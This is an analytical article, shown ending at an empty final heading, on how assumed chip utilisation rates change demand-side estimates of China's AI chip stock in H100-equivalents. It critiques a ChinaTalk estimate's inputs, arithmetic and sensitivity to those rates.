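# How assumptions about fleet utilisation affect estimates of a country's AI chip stock

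## What counts as a country's chip stock, and what utilisation means

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge number of multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. A country's AI chip stock is all the AI chips that its organisations have acquired and not retired, whether or not the chips are running. Governments care about the size of this stock because it limits how large a model the country's companies can train and how many users they can serve. The United States also restricts sales of advanced chips to China, partly to limit China's stock, and needs an estimate of that stock to judge how well the policy works.

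No public register records these chips. *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (OECD, 2023) found that no country had sufficient data even on its own AI compute (computing power). Outside analysts therefore estimate the stock. A supply-side estimate adds up the chips that a country has bought, made and smuggled in, and sometimes those it rents abroad. A demand-side estimate takes the computing work that the country's AI services and laboratories do and divides it by the share of chips that the analyst believes are working at an average moment.

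The utilisation rate, meaning the share of the fleet at work, can change an estimate of the chip stock several-fold. Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, put China's stock at 1.9 million H100-equivalents if 30% of the whole fleet is at work, and at 5.6 million if only 10% is. Corvino assumed the same chatbots, video generators and training runs in both cases.

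### H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in power that a bare count is of little use. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The usual conversion comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research group Epoch AI maintains:

H100e = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of the H100)

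The peak is the manufacturer's figure for 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in both training and serving. It is a "dense" figure, which means it excludes any speedup from skipping zeros.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, peaks at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the H100 peaks at 989 trillion, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The A100's peak speed is therefore 0.32 times the H100's. The ratio is about the same at 8 bits, since a chip's speed generally doubles when the precision halves. The inference company Baseten warns buyers against comparing chips at different precisions, because dividing a 16-bit figure by an 8-bit one makes the ratio wrong by a factor of two.

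Aqib Zakaria, in a supply-side companion article for ChinaTalk under the same title, estimated that China bought 197,789 A100s before American export controls stopped the trade in October 2022. They come to 62,363 H100e. The H20 is a chip of the H100's generation that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market to satisfy later American rules, and it has only about 0.15 of the H100's peak. Zakaria's 1,495,352 H20s therefore come to 223,658 H100e. (The last digits are an artefact of the multiplication. Most of Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals span a factor of about two.)

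China bought nearly thirteen times as many H20s as H800s, but when both are converted to H100 equivalents (H100e), the H20s add up to less than twice as much computing power. The H800 is an earlier export model that does arithmetic as fast as the H100.

### Where the unit misleads

H100e measures only arithmetic performance. This suits training, in which chips multiply large blocks of numbers for weeks. Serving a model, which means running it for users, loads the hardware differently. When processing a prompt, the chip handles all the tokens (pieces of text) together, and arithmetic is the bottleneck. When generating the answer, the chip produces one token at a time and must fetch the model's parameters from memory for each one, so the bottleneck is usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor.

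According to Blablová and Rahman's table, an H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second but fetch only about 3.3 trillion bytes, so it must do roughly 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Generating a token for a single user takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and a 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes. That is roughly one operation per byte, which would leave the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by batching, which means generating tokens for many users on each pass through the parameters. But each user's conversation also takes up memory and bandwidth, which limits the size of the batch.

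The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic and, as Zakaria notes, disproportionately high memory bandwidth. Even if its bandwidth only equalled the H100's, it would need about 45 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, which a much smaller batch can supply. Zakaria calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving, but counts it as 0.15 of an H100 for lack of a better unit. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise the H20s' contribution to Zakaria's total for China from 0.22 million to 1.5 million, and the total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. The 4.1 million figure is unsuitable for judging how fast China could train a model, but 2.8 million is probably too low for estimating how many users it could serve.

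Demand-side estimates have the same flaw in the opposite direction. Suppose an analyst converts tokens into H100e at a rate typical of H100s, but the tokens are actually served by H20s, each of which serves them as fast as an H100. The analyst would then credit those H20s with nearly seven times their actual H100e.

Peak specifications also leave out software and the quality of the engineering around the chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the strongest chip in Chinese mass production in 2025, is rated at about 0.76 of an H100 on paper. Blablová and Rahman report that the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek measured it nearer 0.6 in tests. At 0.6, the 650,000 910Cs in Zakaria's count would come to 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000. The H100 also falls short of its specification. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reached 70 to 75% of its peak on matrix multiplication alone, without the interruptions of a real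 workload.

With newer hardware, the capacity to serve models has grown faster than arithmetic capacity. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li applied the index to the chips sold worldwide and found that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

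A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), puts the growth in total AI chip capacity at 4.6-fold over the year to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each request carries 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 can handle eight times as many requests as the older H200, with only about two and a half times the arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for agents from 50% of its peak compute, so an H100e of Blackwell chips could run about 2.7 times as many agents as an H100e of other chips.

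These figures are modelled, and the exact multiple is not very reliable: in a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half of what the index predicted. The direction of the difference still matters for China because, in Zakaria's count, Blackwell chips reach Chinese users only through smuggling and data centres abroad. A Chinese and an American fleet of equal H100e would therefore probably not support equal numbers of agents.

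ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* acknowledges that a single aggregate figure is incomplete. Analysts still use H100-equivalents (H100e) because manufacturers publish peak arithmetic performance for nearly every chip, whereas any index of serving capacity requires a model of the workload and varies with that workload.

### From the sale to useful arithmetic

A chip goes through several stages between its sale and a useful result, and part of any fleet drops out at each stage. The table shows what happens to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 H100s along the way.

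| Stage | Chips remaining | Ratio that belongs to the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 1,000 | None: this is the chip stock |
| Delivered | 970 | Delivered share: 97% of the stock |
| Installed in racks | 930 | Installed share: 93% of the stock |
| Powered and ready to run | 900 | Installed base: 90% of the stock |
| Allocated to a user | 630 | Allocation rate: 70% of the installed base |
| Busy at an average moment | 400 | Whole-fleet utilisation: 40% of the stock |
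| Doing useful arithmetic | equivalent of 120 at peak speed | Model FLOPs utilisation: 30% for the busy chips, 12% for the stock |

The owner of this fleet could truthfully describe it as 70%, 40% or 12% utilised. A cloud provider's sales department would probably use 70%, since customers pay for allocated chips whether or not they use them. Someone estimating the fleet's size from the work it does would use 40%. An engineer tuning the software would use 12%, the share of the fleet's theoretical peak that goes into a model's computation.

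Estimates start counting chips at different points along this path. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have reached the customer and are ready for installation, though not necessarily online. It does not subtract retired chips, nor does Zakaria subtract chips that have burnt out. This probably makes little difference for now, because Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years and sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the total. If China had scrapped every A100 in Zakaria's count, his total of 2.8 million would fall by about 2%.

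A delivered chip may wait for a building, a cooling system or a grid connection. The installed base is the part of the stock that is in data centres and ready to run, so it does not yet include a rack without power. Data-centre operators often publish a rack occupancy rate, the share of rack space they have filled or let. If the invented fleet's building had room for 1,240 chips, its rack occupancy rate would be 75%, even with every machine switched off.

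The allocation rate is the share of installed chips that someone has rented or that a company has assigned to one of its teams. An allocated chip can still be idle for long stretches. For serving, Corvino lists three reasons: demand falls overnight, operators hold capacity back for sudden peaks, and chips wait between requests. Serving utilisation is the share of chips deployed for serving that are processing requests at an average moment. If all 630 allocated chips in the invented fleet serve models and 400 are processing requests at an average moment, serving utilisation is 63%. Corvino assumes 40 to 70% for China.

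Whole-fleet utilisation is the same number of busy chips divided by the entire stock. It must be lower than serving utilisation because the stock also includes chips in transit, clusters still being brought into service, training hardware between runs and reserves for future demand. Corvino assumes 10 to 30% for China. A country could, for instance, have serving utilisation of 55% and whole-fleet utilisation of 20% in the same month, so quoting one figure does not refute the other.

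Finally, a busy chip may do little useful work. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the arithmetic that a model's computation strictly needs, as a share of what the chips could have done at peak in the same time. (FLOPs are floating-point operations, here additions and multiplications.) No operator reaches 100%, because even matrix multiplication alone reaches only about three-quarters of peak. A low MFU does not necessarily mean there is spare capacity, since a chip that generates answers for users may be fetching parameters as fast as its memory allows while most of its arithmetic units are idle. MFU also depends on the period measured, and including the hours when a cluster was down for repairs gives a lower figure.

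Some arithmetic is also redundant. An agent repeatedly reuses the context it has built up, and if the chip has cleared that context from memory to make room for other users, the chip must compute it again. Standard monitoring shows the chip as fully utilised throughout, as the storage company WEKA points out in *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026). This recomputation does happen, but WEKA sells a remedy for it, and its press release can't be used to judge how common the problem is.

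### The basic identity

Every demand-side estimate rests on one line of arithmetic:

chip stock = average work ÷ whole-fleet utilisation

The stock and the average work are both measured in H100e. Average work is the number of H100s that would do all of the country's AI computing if they ran nonstop. For example, DeepSeek disclosed that training its V3 model took 2.788 million H800-hours, which Corvino uses as an anchor. A year has 8,760 hours, so the run is equivalent to about 318 H100s working for a year. If 20% of a fleet were busy on average, that much work would imply a stock of about 1,600 H100e.

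Dividing the work by the rate is valid only if both refer to the same stage. In the invented fleet, an analyst who can see 400 busy chips should divide by 40%, which gives 1,000. One who has calculated the useful arithmetic, equivalent to 120 chips at peak, should divide by 12%, which also gives 1,000. The two rates are easy to swap, and the estimate is then wrong even though every input is correct. Dividing busy chips by the arithmetic rate (400 ÷ 0.12) gives 3,333, about eleven times the 300 that comes from dividing useful arithmetic by the busy rate (120 ÷ 0.40).

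Which stage the work belongs to depends on how the analyst measured it. DeepSeek's chip-hours count the time chips spent on the job, which already includes their inefficiency, so they need no adjustment for MFU. An analyst who instead calculates the necessary operations from the size of the model and its training text is counting only useful arithmetic, and does need to adjust for MFU. Serving estimates usually convert tokens into chips using throughput, the number of tokens a chip processes in an hour. If throughput is measured on a real chip under load, it already reflects the time the chip spends waiting for its memory. Corvino names this wait as one of the reasons serving utilisation is below 100%, so applying that utilisation figure to measured throughput could count the waiting time twice.

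Correcting for the same idle chips twice is a harder error to spot. Suppose the analyst who sees 400 busy chips first divides by the serving utilisation of 63% and correctly gets 630 chips deployed for serving. Dividing 630 by the whole-fleet rate of 40% then gives 1,575, over 50% more than the 1,000 chips in the fleet, because the whole-fleet rate already accounts for the idle serving chips. The second step should instead use the share of the stock that is deployed, busy or not, which is also 63% (630 of 1,000). Corvino divides by a serving rate and then by a whole-fleet rate, so whether his result is sound depends on what exactly his 20% describes.

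Utilisation also has to be weighted by each chip's computing power. If a fleet has 500 H100s that never stop and 500 H20s that never start, half of its chips are busy, but that half holds 500 of the fleet's 575 H100e, so utilisation as the identity requires it is 87%. China's fleet is far more mixed than the American one, with weak and strong chips from a dozen makers, so a survey that only counted idle machines there could badly overstate or understate utilisation.

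### Territory, ownership and access

"China's chips" can mean the chips on Chinese territory, the chips Chinese organisations own, or the chips they can use. Remote access, through a foreign cloud provider or a leased data centre, has made these three counts differ. One of the largest projects in Zakaria's count is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A chip there that Oracle owns and ByteDance rents is Malaysian by territory, American by ownership and Chinese by access. Anyone who adds national totals based on different definitions will count it two or three times.

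The choice makes a large difference to the Chinese figure. Zakaria's estimate of 2.8 million H100e includes about 1.0 million abroad that Chinese firms access remotely. He is least certain about this part, which he puts between 0.6 and 1.8 million. Without it, the total falls to about 1.8 million. Strictly defined, a chip stock is based on acquisition, so China's includes chips that a Chinese company has bought and placed in Malaysia but not chips that it rents there. Epoch AI tracks ownership and use separately. In September 2026 it added a database of chip users to its existing databases of total sales and owners, as it explained in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

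Demand-side estimates must use the same boundaries, because a measure of computing demand does not show where the computing was done. If Chinese firms do a third of their computing on rented chips abroad, and an analyst divides all of it by a utilisation rate for the chips they own, the estimate of the owned stock will be 50% too high. Leaving out foreign demand makes the estimate too low. For example, DeepSeek has many users outside China whose requests run on Chinese hardware, and a tally of what Chinese residents consume would omit those requests.

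The right boundary depends on the question. The access figure is more relevant to what Chinese laboratories can train and serve today. If the US government closed foreign data centres to Chinese customers, they would be left with roughly the computing power counted in the territorial figure. Judging by Zakaria's numbers, they would lose more than a third of their computing power, much of it in chips better than those they have in China.

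## Estimating China's chip stock from its AI workloads

Corvino published his estimate in ChinaTalk in April 2026, the day after Zakaria's count of chips. He offered it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation for others to correct, and warned that it involved more guesswork than the count. He lists what Chinese organisations do with AI, works out how many H100s each use would keep busy around the clock, adds the chips needed for training, and scales the result up for idle chips:

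chip stock = (serving work ÷ serving utilisation + training chips) ÷ whole-fleet utilisation

2.8 million = (237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20

All quantities are in H100e. The two divisions magnify any error in the workload estimates. Overestimating serving work by one H100e adds about nine to the estimated stock (1 ÷ 0.55 ÷ 0.20), and overestimating training chips by one adds five (1 ÷ 0.20).

### Serving

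The largest serving category is business use through an application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. Corvino puts it at about 50,000 H100e, or 21% of the serving total. He assigns 30,000 to recommendation algorithms, 45,000 to a miscellaneous group that includes surveillance, and only about 1,000 to some 300 million casual users. These categories add up to 126,000. The other 111,000 covers uses he discusses without giving figures, such as video generation and foreign users whose requests run on Chinese servers.

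Where he can express a use in tokens, Corvino assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour. That is 19.2 million a day, or about 7 billion a year, so:

H100e running continuously = tokens per year ÷ 7 billion

Companies disclose little about business use, so Corvino starts from American evidence. *The state of enterprise AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that nearly 200 organisations had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens through OpenAI's API, and that over 9,000 had each processed more than 10 billion. Corvino counts each organisation at its threshold, so 200 at 1 trillion and 9,000 at 10 billion make 290 trillion tokens. Dividing by 7 billion tokens per H100e gives about 41,000 H100e.

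Corvino adds Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and companies' internal systems to this figure, based on his impression of how well each is doing compared with OpenAI. He then sets Chinese demand at 40% of American demand, because Chinese business software uses AI less deeply. His figure of 50,000 for China implies an American total of about 125,000, two-thirds of which rests on his impression of OpenAI's rivals. He would accept anything from 20,000 to 70,000 for China, and changing only that number moves the final stock estimate from 2.5 million to 3.0 million.

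The OpenAI figures are also poorly suited to this estimate. Corvino treats the token counts as one year of American use, but OpenAI gave no period for them and its customers are spread around the world. This could make his starting point too high, although he also counts every customer at its threshold, which lowers the total by much more. According to SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, a newsletter article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, OpenAI handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. Over a year, that would be nearly eleven times Corvino's 290 trillion. At 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e, that volume would keep about 450,000 H100e busy.

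Corvino's figure of 1,000 H100e for casual users does not follow from the stated throughput. China's internet registry, CNNIC, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, including people who had tried it only once. From this Corvino infers 175 to 240 million regular users and perhaps 300 million casual ones, who each use about 1,000 tokens a day. Casual users would therefore use 300 billion tokens a day, which would take about 15,600 H100e at 19.2 million tokens each. He may have assumed that small models that need less compute answer these queries, or the figure may be a mistake. Using 15,600 would raise the final stock estimate by about 130,000 H100e, or 5%.

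Recommendation and surveillance workloads have no token counts to convert. The 30,000 H100e for recommendation covers the systems that rank videos and goods on platforms such as Douyin and Taobao. Corvino acknowledges that much of this work runs on specialised chips that are hard to compare with an H100. He also notes that the load hardly falls at night. Dividing it by a utilisation rate of 55% therefore probably overstates the number of chips needed, because overnight troughs are one of his reasons for choosing such a low rate.

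He is least confident in the miscellaneous 45,000, which covers government surveillance, military-related systems, industrial uses and anything he has overlooked. He says China has 600 to 700 million cameras. A chip in the camera can detect a person, but recognising the same person across many cameras may need data-centre hardware. There is almost no public evidence of military use. After both divisions, this guess accounts for about 410,000 of the 2.8 million.

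### Training

A training cluster runs at full load for weeks or months and then sits idle or serves users until the next run. Corvino therefore estimates the chip-hours that all Chinese training uses in a year and asks how many chips could supply them.

Corvino starts from DeepSeek's disclosure for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens and 0.124 million for the later stages, 2.788 million in all. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these are also H100e-hours. Corvino multiplies them by 1.5, to about 4.2 million, because he believes that Chinese laboratories understate how much computing they use. A low figure makes a laboratory look efficient and plays down its need for chips that the United States restricts.

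The disclosed number is plausible without this increase. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters per token, so pre-training needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is roughly 343 trillion operations per second per chip, or 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak and 35% of its 16-bit peak. This speed is plausible, whereas it would be implausibly high if DeepSeek had hidden many of its chip-hours.

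DeepSeek states that its figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that change one component of a model to find out what it contributes. Corvino adds an allowance for such experiments later, so he counts them twice if part of his factor of 1.5 also covers them. Even if his entire training total scaled with that factor, removing it would lower the final stock estimate by only about 0.2 million.

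The step from one model to a whole country depends much more on judgement. Corvino assumes several frontier runs a year at each of five large companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent), with an allowance for ablations, failed experiments and training on human feedback. He adds ten mid-sized laboratories, five state or military-related organisations, video and image models, and simulation for self-driving cars. A further 50 million H100e-hours go to research outside these runs. The total is about 298 million H100e-hours a year, equal to 71 runs of V3 at the increased figure. (The 50 million must already be part of the 298 million, since 298 million alone produces his number of chips.)

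Corvino then assumes that training clusters work four months a year, at 80% utilisation while they run:

2,920 hours × 0.80 = 2,336 hours per chip per year

298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 chips

If the same clusters trained all year at 80%, about 43,000 chips would be enough. The four-month assumption therefore triples the estimated number of training chips, and Corvino cites no evidence for it.

### From workloads to a stock

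Dividing 237,000 by the serving utilisation of 55% gives about 431,000 chips deployed for serving. Adding the training chips, using unrounded figures, gives a total of about 558,000 H100e. Corvino calls this the floor, meaning the fewest chips China could use to do the work. Dividing the floor by 20% gives 2.8 million H100e, compared with 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

The 55% and the 20% are the midpoints of the ranges Corvino considers plausible. He attributes them to conversations with experts and to the "common wisdom" of the literature on utilisation, but names no operator, measurement or study for either. He describes the choice of rate as contested and the most important factor in the calculation, calls the sensitivity of the result "dire", and asks for more research. He estimates that each percentage point of whole-fleet utilisation changes the estimated stock by about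 186,000 H100e, on average over the range from 10 to 30%.

The final step also divides the wrong number by 20%. Under Corvino's definition of whole-fleet utilisation, he should divide only the number of busy chips. That number is 271,000, made up of 237,000 for serving and an average of 34,000 for training (298 million hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing it by 20% gives a stock of 1.4 million, half his answer.

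Corvino instead divides the floor of 558,000 by 20% to get 2.8 million. The floor already includes idle serving chips and allows for the eight months a year when training clusters are not training, yet he gives training hardware sitting idle between runs as one reason the 20% is so low. His estimate is consistent only if 20% is the share of the stock that is deployed, whether busy or not. Counting only busy chips, it implies a whole-fleet utilisation of 9.7%, just below the bottom of his own range.

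The table shows how much of the calculation rests on published figures. "Disclosed" means a company or agency published the number, "inferred" means Corvino derived it from published numbers, and "guessed" means it rests on his judgement.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's training run | 2.788 million H800-hours | Disclosed |
| OpenAI's largest API customers | Nearly 200 above 1 trillion tokens, over 9,000 above 10 billion | Disclosed, but not as yearly or American figures |
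| People in China who have used generative AI | 602 million | Disclosed |
| Casual users | 300 million | Inferred |
| Tokens per casual user | 1,000 a day | Guessed |
| Throughput | 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour | Guessed, with no source given |
| American business demand | About 125,000 H100e | 41,000 inferred, the rest guessed |
| Chinese business demand | 40% of American | Guessed |
| Recommendation algorithms | 30,000 H100e | Guessed |
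| Surveillance and miscellaneous | 45,000 H100e | Guessed |
| Correction for under-reported training | 1.5 times | Guessed |
| All training in China | 298 million H100e-hours a year | Guessed, starting from DeepSeek's run |
| Working time of training clusters | Four months a year at 80% | Guessed |
| Serving utilisation | 55% | Guessed |
| Whole-fleet utilisation | 20% | Guessed |

Two of the disclosed figures each cover a single company, one of which is American, and the third is a count of people, so none of them measures how much computing China does as a whole.

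Zakaria's count of chips also came to 2.8 million, and the two writers compared results only after both had finished. ChinaTalk thought the agreement meant they might be roughly right, but claimed confidence only to within an order of magnitude. Corvino adds that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The agreement is weak support for his result, because other utilisation rates in his own range would have given 1.9 or 5.6 million. The totals also cover different sets of chips, since Zakaria's includes those China uses remotely, while Corvino's 20% refers to chips China has purchased.

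### The objection from official token counts

A reader of the ChinaTalk article asked how its estimate could fit with the Chinese government's claim that the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day, which the reader calculated would imply 7.3 million H100e. The calculation is correct at Corvino's throughput of 19.2 million tokens per H100e per day, but the conflict is worse than the reader suggested. The 7.3 million assumes chips running nonstop, so it should be compared with his figure of 237,000 rather than his 2.8 million. After both utilisation adjustments, the implied stock would be about 67 million H100e, more than three times the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world at the time.

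The official figure comes from the National Data Bureau, the government's data agency. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported it as the daily average for March 2026. Most of it appears to come from ByteDance. *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens* (Cheng, 2026) reported the company's announcement that its Doubao model was handling over 120 trillion tokens a day. That was on 2 April, days before Corvino's article.

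Since 67 million is impossible, either the official tokens take much less compute to process than Corvino's or his throughput figure is far too low. For 237,000 H100e to process 140 trillion tokens a day, each would have to process about 25 million an hour, 31 times his figure. Such speeds may be realistic, since LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) gives 5,700 output tokens a second, or over 20 million an hour, for each server of H20s at the Chinese company Ant Group.

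Corvino's token counts look too low, judging by OpenAI's and Doubao's daily volumes, which would make his estimate of 237,000 too small. His throughput may also be too low, which would make the estimate too large. Correcting both would therefore not necessarily lower it. The estimate could be roughly right if the two errors happen to be of similar size, but nothing in his method ensures that they are.

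Other replies questioned the workloads themselves. One reader was surprised that Corvino's breakdown gives science a third more computing than domestic video production. Another argued that an agent's task uses far more computing than a single question, so the number of agents running at once would be a better measure of demand than tokens.

### Growth scenarios for the end of 2026

Corvino also projects the stock China would need by the end of 2026. He notes that the world's token use has grown about fivefold a year and sees no particular reason why China should differ. His scenarios multiply serving work by two, five and ten, while keeping the training pool at 128,000 chips and whole-fleet utilisation at 20%. The projected number of idle chips therefore rises with the number of busy ones. The last column below shows what would happen if China instead bought no more chips and used more of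 its existing 2.8 million.

| Growth in serving work | Floor, H100e | Stock at 20% | Share of the 2.8 million needed with no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 million | 2.8 million | 20% |
| Twofold | 0.99 million | About 5 million | 35% |
| Fivefold | 2.3 million | About 11 million | 82% |
| Tenfold | 4.4 million | About 22 million | 159% (impossible) |

If demand doubled, a country with four-fifths of its chips in reserve, in transit or not yet online could meet it by bringing some of them into service. Holding the utilisation rate at 20% rules this out, because it means assuming that Chinese companies keep buying enough chips to leave the same share unused as demand multiplies. Corvino himself doubts the highest scenario, which would give China more chips than the world had in spring 2026.

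The scenarios also assume that the number of chips needed grows as fast as token use, although better software and models reduce the hardware needed per token. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that token use is growing four- to sevenfold a year, but demand for hardware only about 2.5- to fivefold. If a fivefold rise in tokens required three to four times the hardware, Corvino's middle scenario would come to between 7 and 9 million H100e instead of 11 million.

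Chinese token use has grown much faster than fivefold a year. CGTN reported that the official daily average rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, which is growth of at least 25-fold a year. By June it had passed 500 trillion, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). That is 3.6 times the March level, already well beyond Corvino's twofold scenario for the whole year.

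The chip stock does not seem to have kept pace. In November 2026 ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new supply model to estimate that chips rented abroad made up roughly a fifth of China's computing supply. Those chips amount to about 1.2 million H100e, which implies a total of around 6 million, about twice the April figure. Some of the increase may come from the change of model. If the token counts are even roughly comparable over time, each chip was handling more tokens by the middle of the year, through higher utilisation, higher throughput or a shift towards tokens that need less compute. Corvino's scenarios hold all three constant.

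## How far the result moves when the utilisation assumption changes

In ChinaTalk, Corvino gave results only for whole-fleet rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The results for other rates, and the combinations and averages that follow, are new calculations from his inputs, which he did not publish himself. In symbols, his last step is:

S = W ÷ u

S is the chip stock, u is the whole-fleet rate and W is his floor of 558,000 H100e.

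### Why low rates are the most sensitive

The slope of this curve, or the rate at which S changes with u, is −W/u², so the estimated stock falls as assumed utilisation rises. Because u is squared, the curve is four times as steep at 10% as at 20%. Lowering assumed utilisation by one percentage point adds about 64,000 H100e to the estimate when starting from 30%, about 147,000 from 20%, and about 507,000 from 11%.

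Corvino's figure of 186,000 H100e per percentage point is an average over utilisation from 10% to 30%, and the estimate changes at that rate only near 17%. At 20%, it changes by about 140,000 H100e per point, so his figure overstates the effect by a third. At 10%, it changes by 558,000 H100e per point, three times his figure.

Proportional errors are simpler because the elasticity of S with respect to u (the percentage change in S for a 1% change in u) is −1 everywhere on the curve. Halving the rate doubles the stock, whether the rate falls from 60% to 30% or from 20% to 10%. An error of one percentage point has a larger effect at low rates because it is a larger share of the rate. Even with W exactly right, an analyst would have to know that the rate lies between 16% and 27% to know the stock to within a quarter either way.

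Official statisticians routinely use the same division. The Federal Reserve estimates the capacity of most American industries by dividing an index of production by a utilisation rate, as its *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* explains. If production stands at 100 and factories run at 80%, capacity is 125. An error of one percentage point in the utilisation rate changes the capacity estimate by about 1.3% when utilisation is 80%, compared with 5.3% when it is 20%.

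The Federal Reserve also has much better rates to work with. Corvino had no survey to draw on, while most of the Federal Reserve's rates come from a quarterly Census Bureau survey of plants. For most industries, Federal Reserve statisticians then fit the resulting capacity figures to data on the industry's capital. Even so, an older private survey had given higher rates on average than the Census Bureau's. The two surveys overlapped for 14 years, and the Federal Reserve had to adjust the level of its figures to join them.

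Epidemiologists use the method with low rates and have studied how this affects their estimates. In *Sample Size Calculations for Population Size Estimation Studies Using Multiplier Methods*, Fearon, Chabata and colleagues (2017) planned an estimate of the number of sex workers in Harare, Zimbabwe. They would count the women who had attended one clinic, survey sex workers across the city to find what share had attended it, and divide the count by the share. They found that the estimate was highly uncertain, especially when the share was small, and more sensitive to uncertainty in the share than in the count.

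Their planning figures show why. If the true population was 15,000, the 85 women who had attended in the previous month would be 0.6% of it. In a survey of 1,500 people, about nine would say they had attended, and three more such answers would cut the estimated population by a quarter. Over 24 months, 2,227 women had attended, or 14.8%. That would give about 220 such answers, and three more would hardly change the estimate. Fearon and colleagues, who chose six months, therefore advise researchers to consider a longer period, but warn that people remember distant visits less reliably.

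Chip analysts sometimes have a similar choice, because they can measure work at different stages. In the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 chips, an analyst could get the total by dividing the 630 allocated chips by 63%, or by dividing useful arithmetic equivalent to 120 chips by 12%. If each rate is one percentage point too low, the first calculation overestimates the fleet by 16 chips and the second by 91. When available, a count of powered or rented chips is therefore a better starting point than a count of tokens or operations.

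### Why a symmetric range gives a lopsided result

Corvino's range for whole-fleet utilisation is 10% to 30%, centred on 20%. The resulting stock estimates extend 2.8 million H100e above his central estimate but only 0.9 million below it.

Using the average utilisation rate also underestimates the average stock. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The average rate of 20% gives a stock of 2.8 million, but the two possible rates give stocks of 5.6 million and 1.9 million, which average 3.7 million. This follows from Jensen's inequality. When a curve bends upwards, as 1/u does, the average of its values is higher than its value at the average.

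A more realistic assumption is that every rate between 10% and 30% is equally likely. The mean stock is then:

W × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) ≈ 3.1 million H100e

If rates near 20% are more likely, with the probability falling steadily to zero at 10% and 30%, the mean stock is about 2.9 million. Either correction is small compared with the other errors in the estimate, but the correction grows quickly when the range includes very low rates. If every rate between 5% and 35% is equally likely, the midpoint is still 20%, but the mean stock rises to 3.6 million.

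2.8 million is still a reasonable central estimate if read as a median. If the rate is equally likely to be above or below 20%, the stock is equally likely to be below or above 2.8 million. The mean matters when adding estimates for several countries, because the mean of the total is the sum of the countries' means, which is generally not true of medians.

Some analysts may be more comfortable judging a utilisation rate to within a factor than to within a number of percentage points. For them, the middle of Corvino's 10% to 30% range is about 17%, which is a factor of about 1.7 from each end. A rate of 17% gives a stock of 3.2 million H100e, and the stock estimates at the ends of the range differ from this by the same factor.

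### Changing both rates at once

Corvino varies only the whole-fleet rate, but he also considers any serving utilisation between 40% and 70% plausible. The table shows his calculation repeated for both ranges, with the serving work kept at 237,000 H100e and the training pool at 128,000. Only the middle row contains results he published.

| Serving utilisation | Stock at 10% whole-fleet | Stock at 20% whole-fleet | Stock at 30% whole-fleet |
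|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.2 million | 3.6 million | 2.4 million |
| 55% | 5.6 million | 2.8 million | 1.9 million |
| 70% | 4.7 million | 2.3 million | 1.6 million |

The highest result is 4.6 times the lowest, compared with three times when only the whole-fleet rate varies. Serving utilisation matters less because its range is proportionally narrower and it affects only the serving chips, which make up 77% of the 558,000. A 1% rise in the serving rate therefore lowers the estimated stock by about 0.77%, while a 1% rise in the whole-fleet rate lowers it by 1%.

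The table's extreme estimates, 7.2 million and 1.6 million, may be more plausible than they look, because the two rates probably move together. When chips are scarce, companies have reason both to work their servers harder and to install new deliveries quickly, and they have less reason to do either when chips are plentiful. If so, an analyst who treated the rates as independent would give the extreme estimates too little weight.

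### What the 20% refers to

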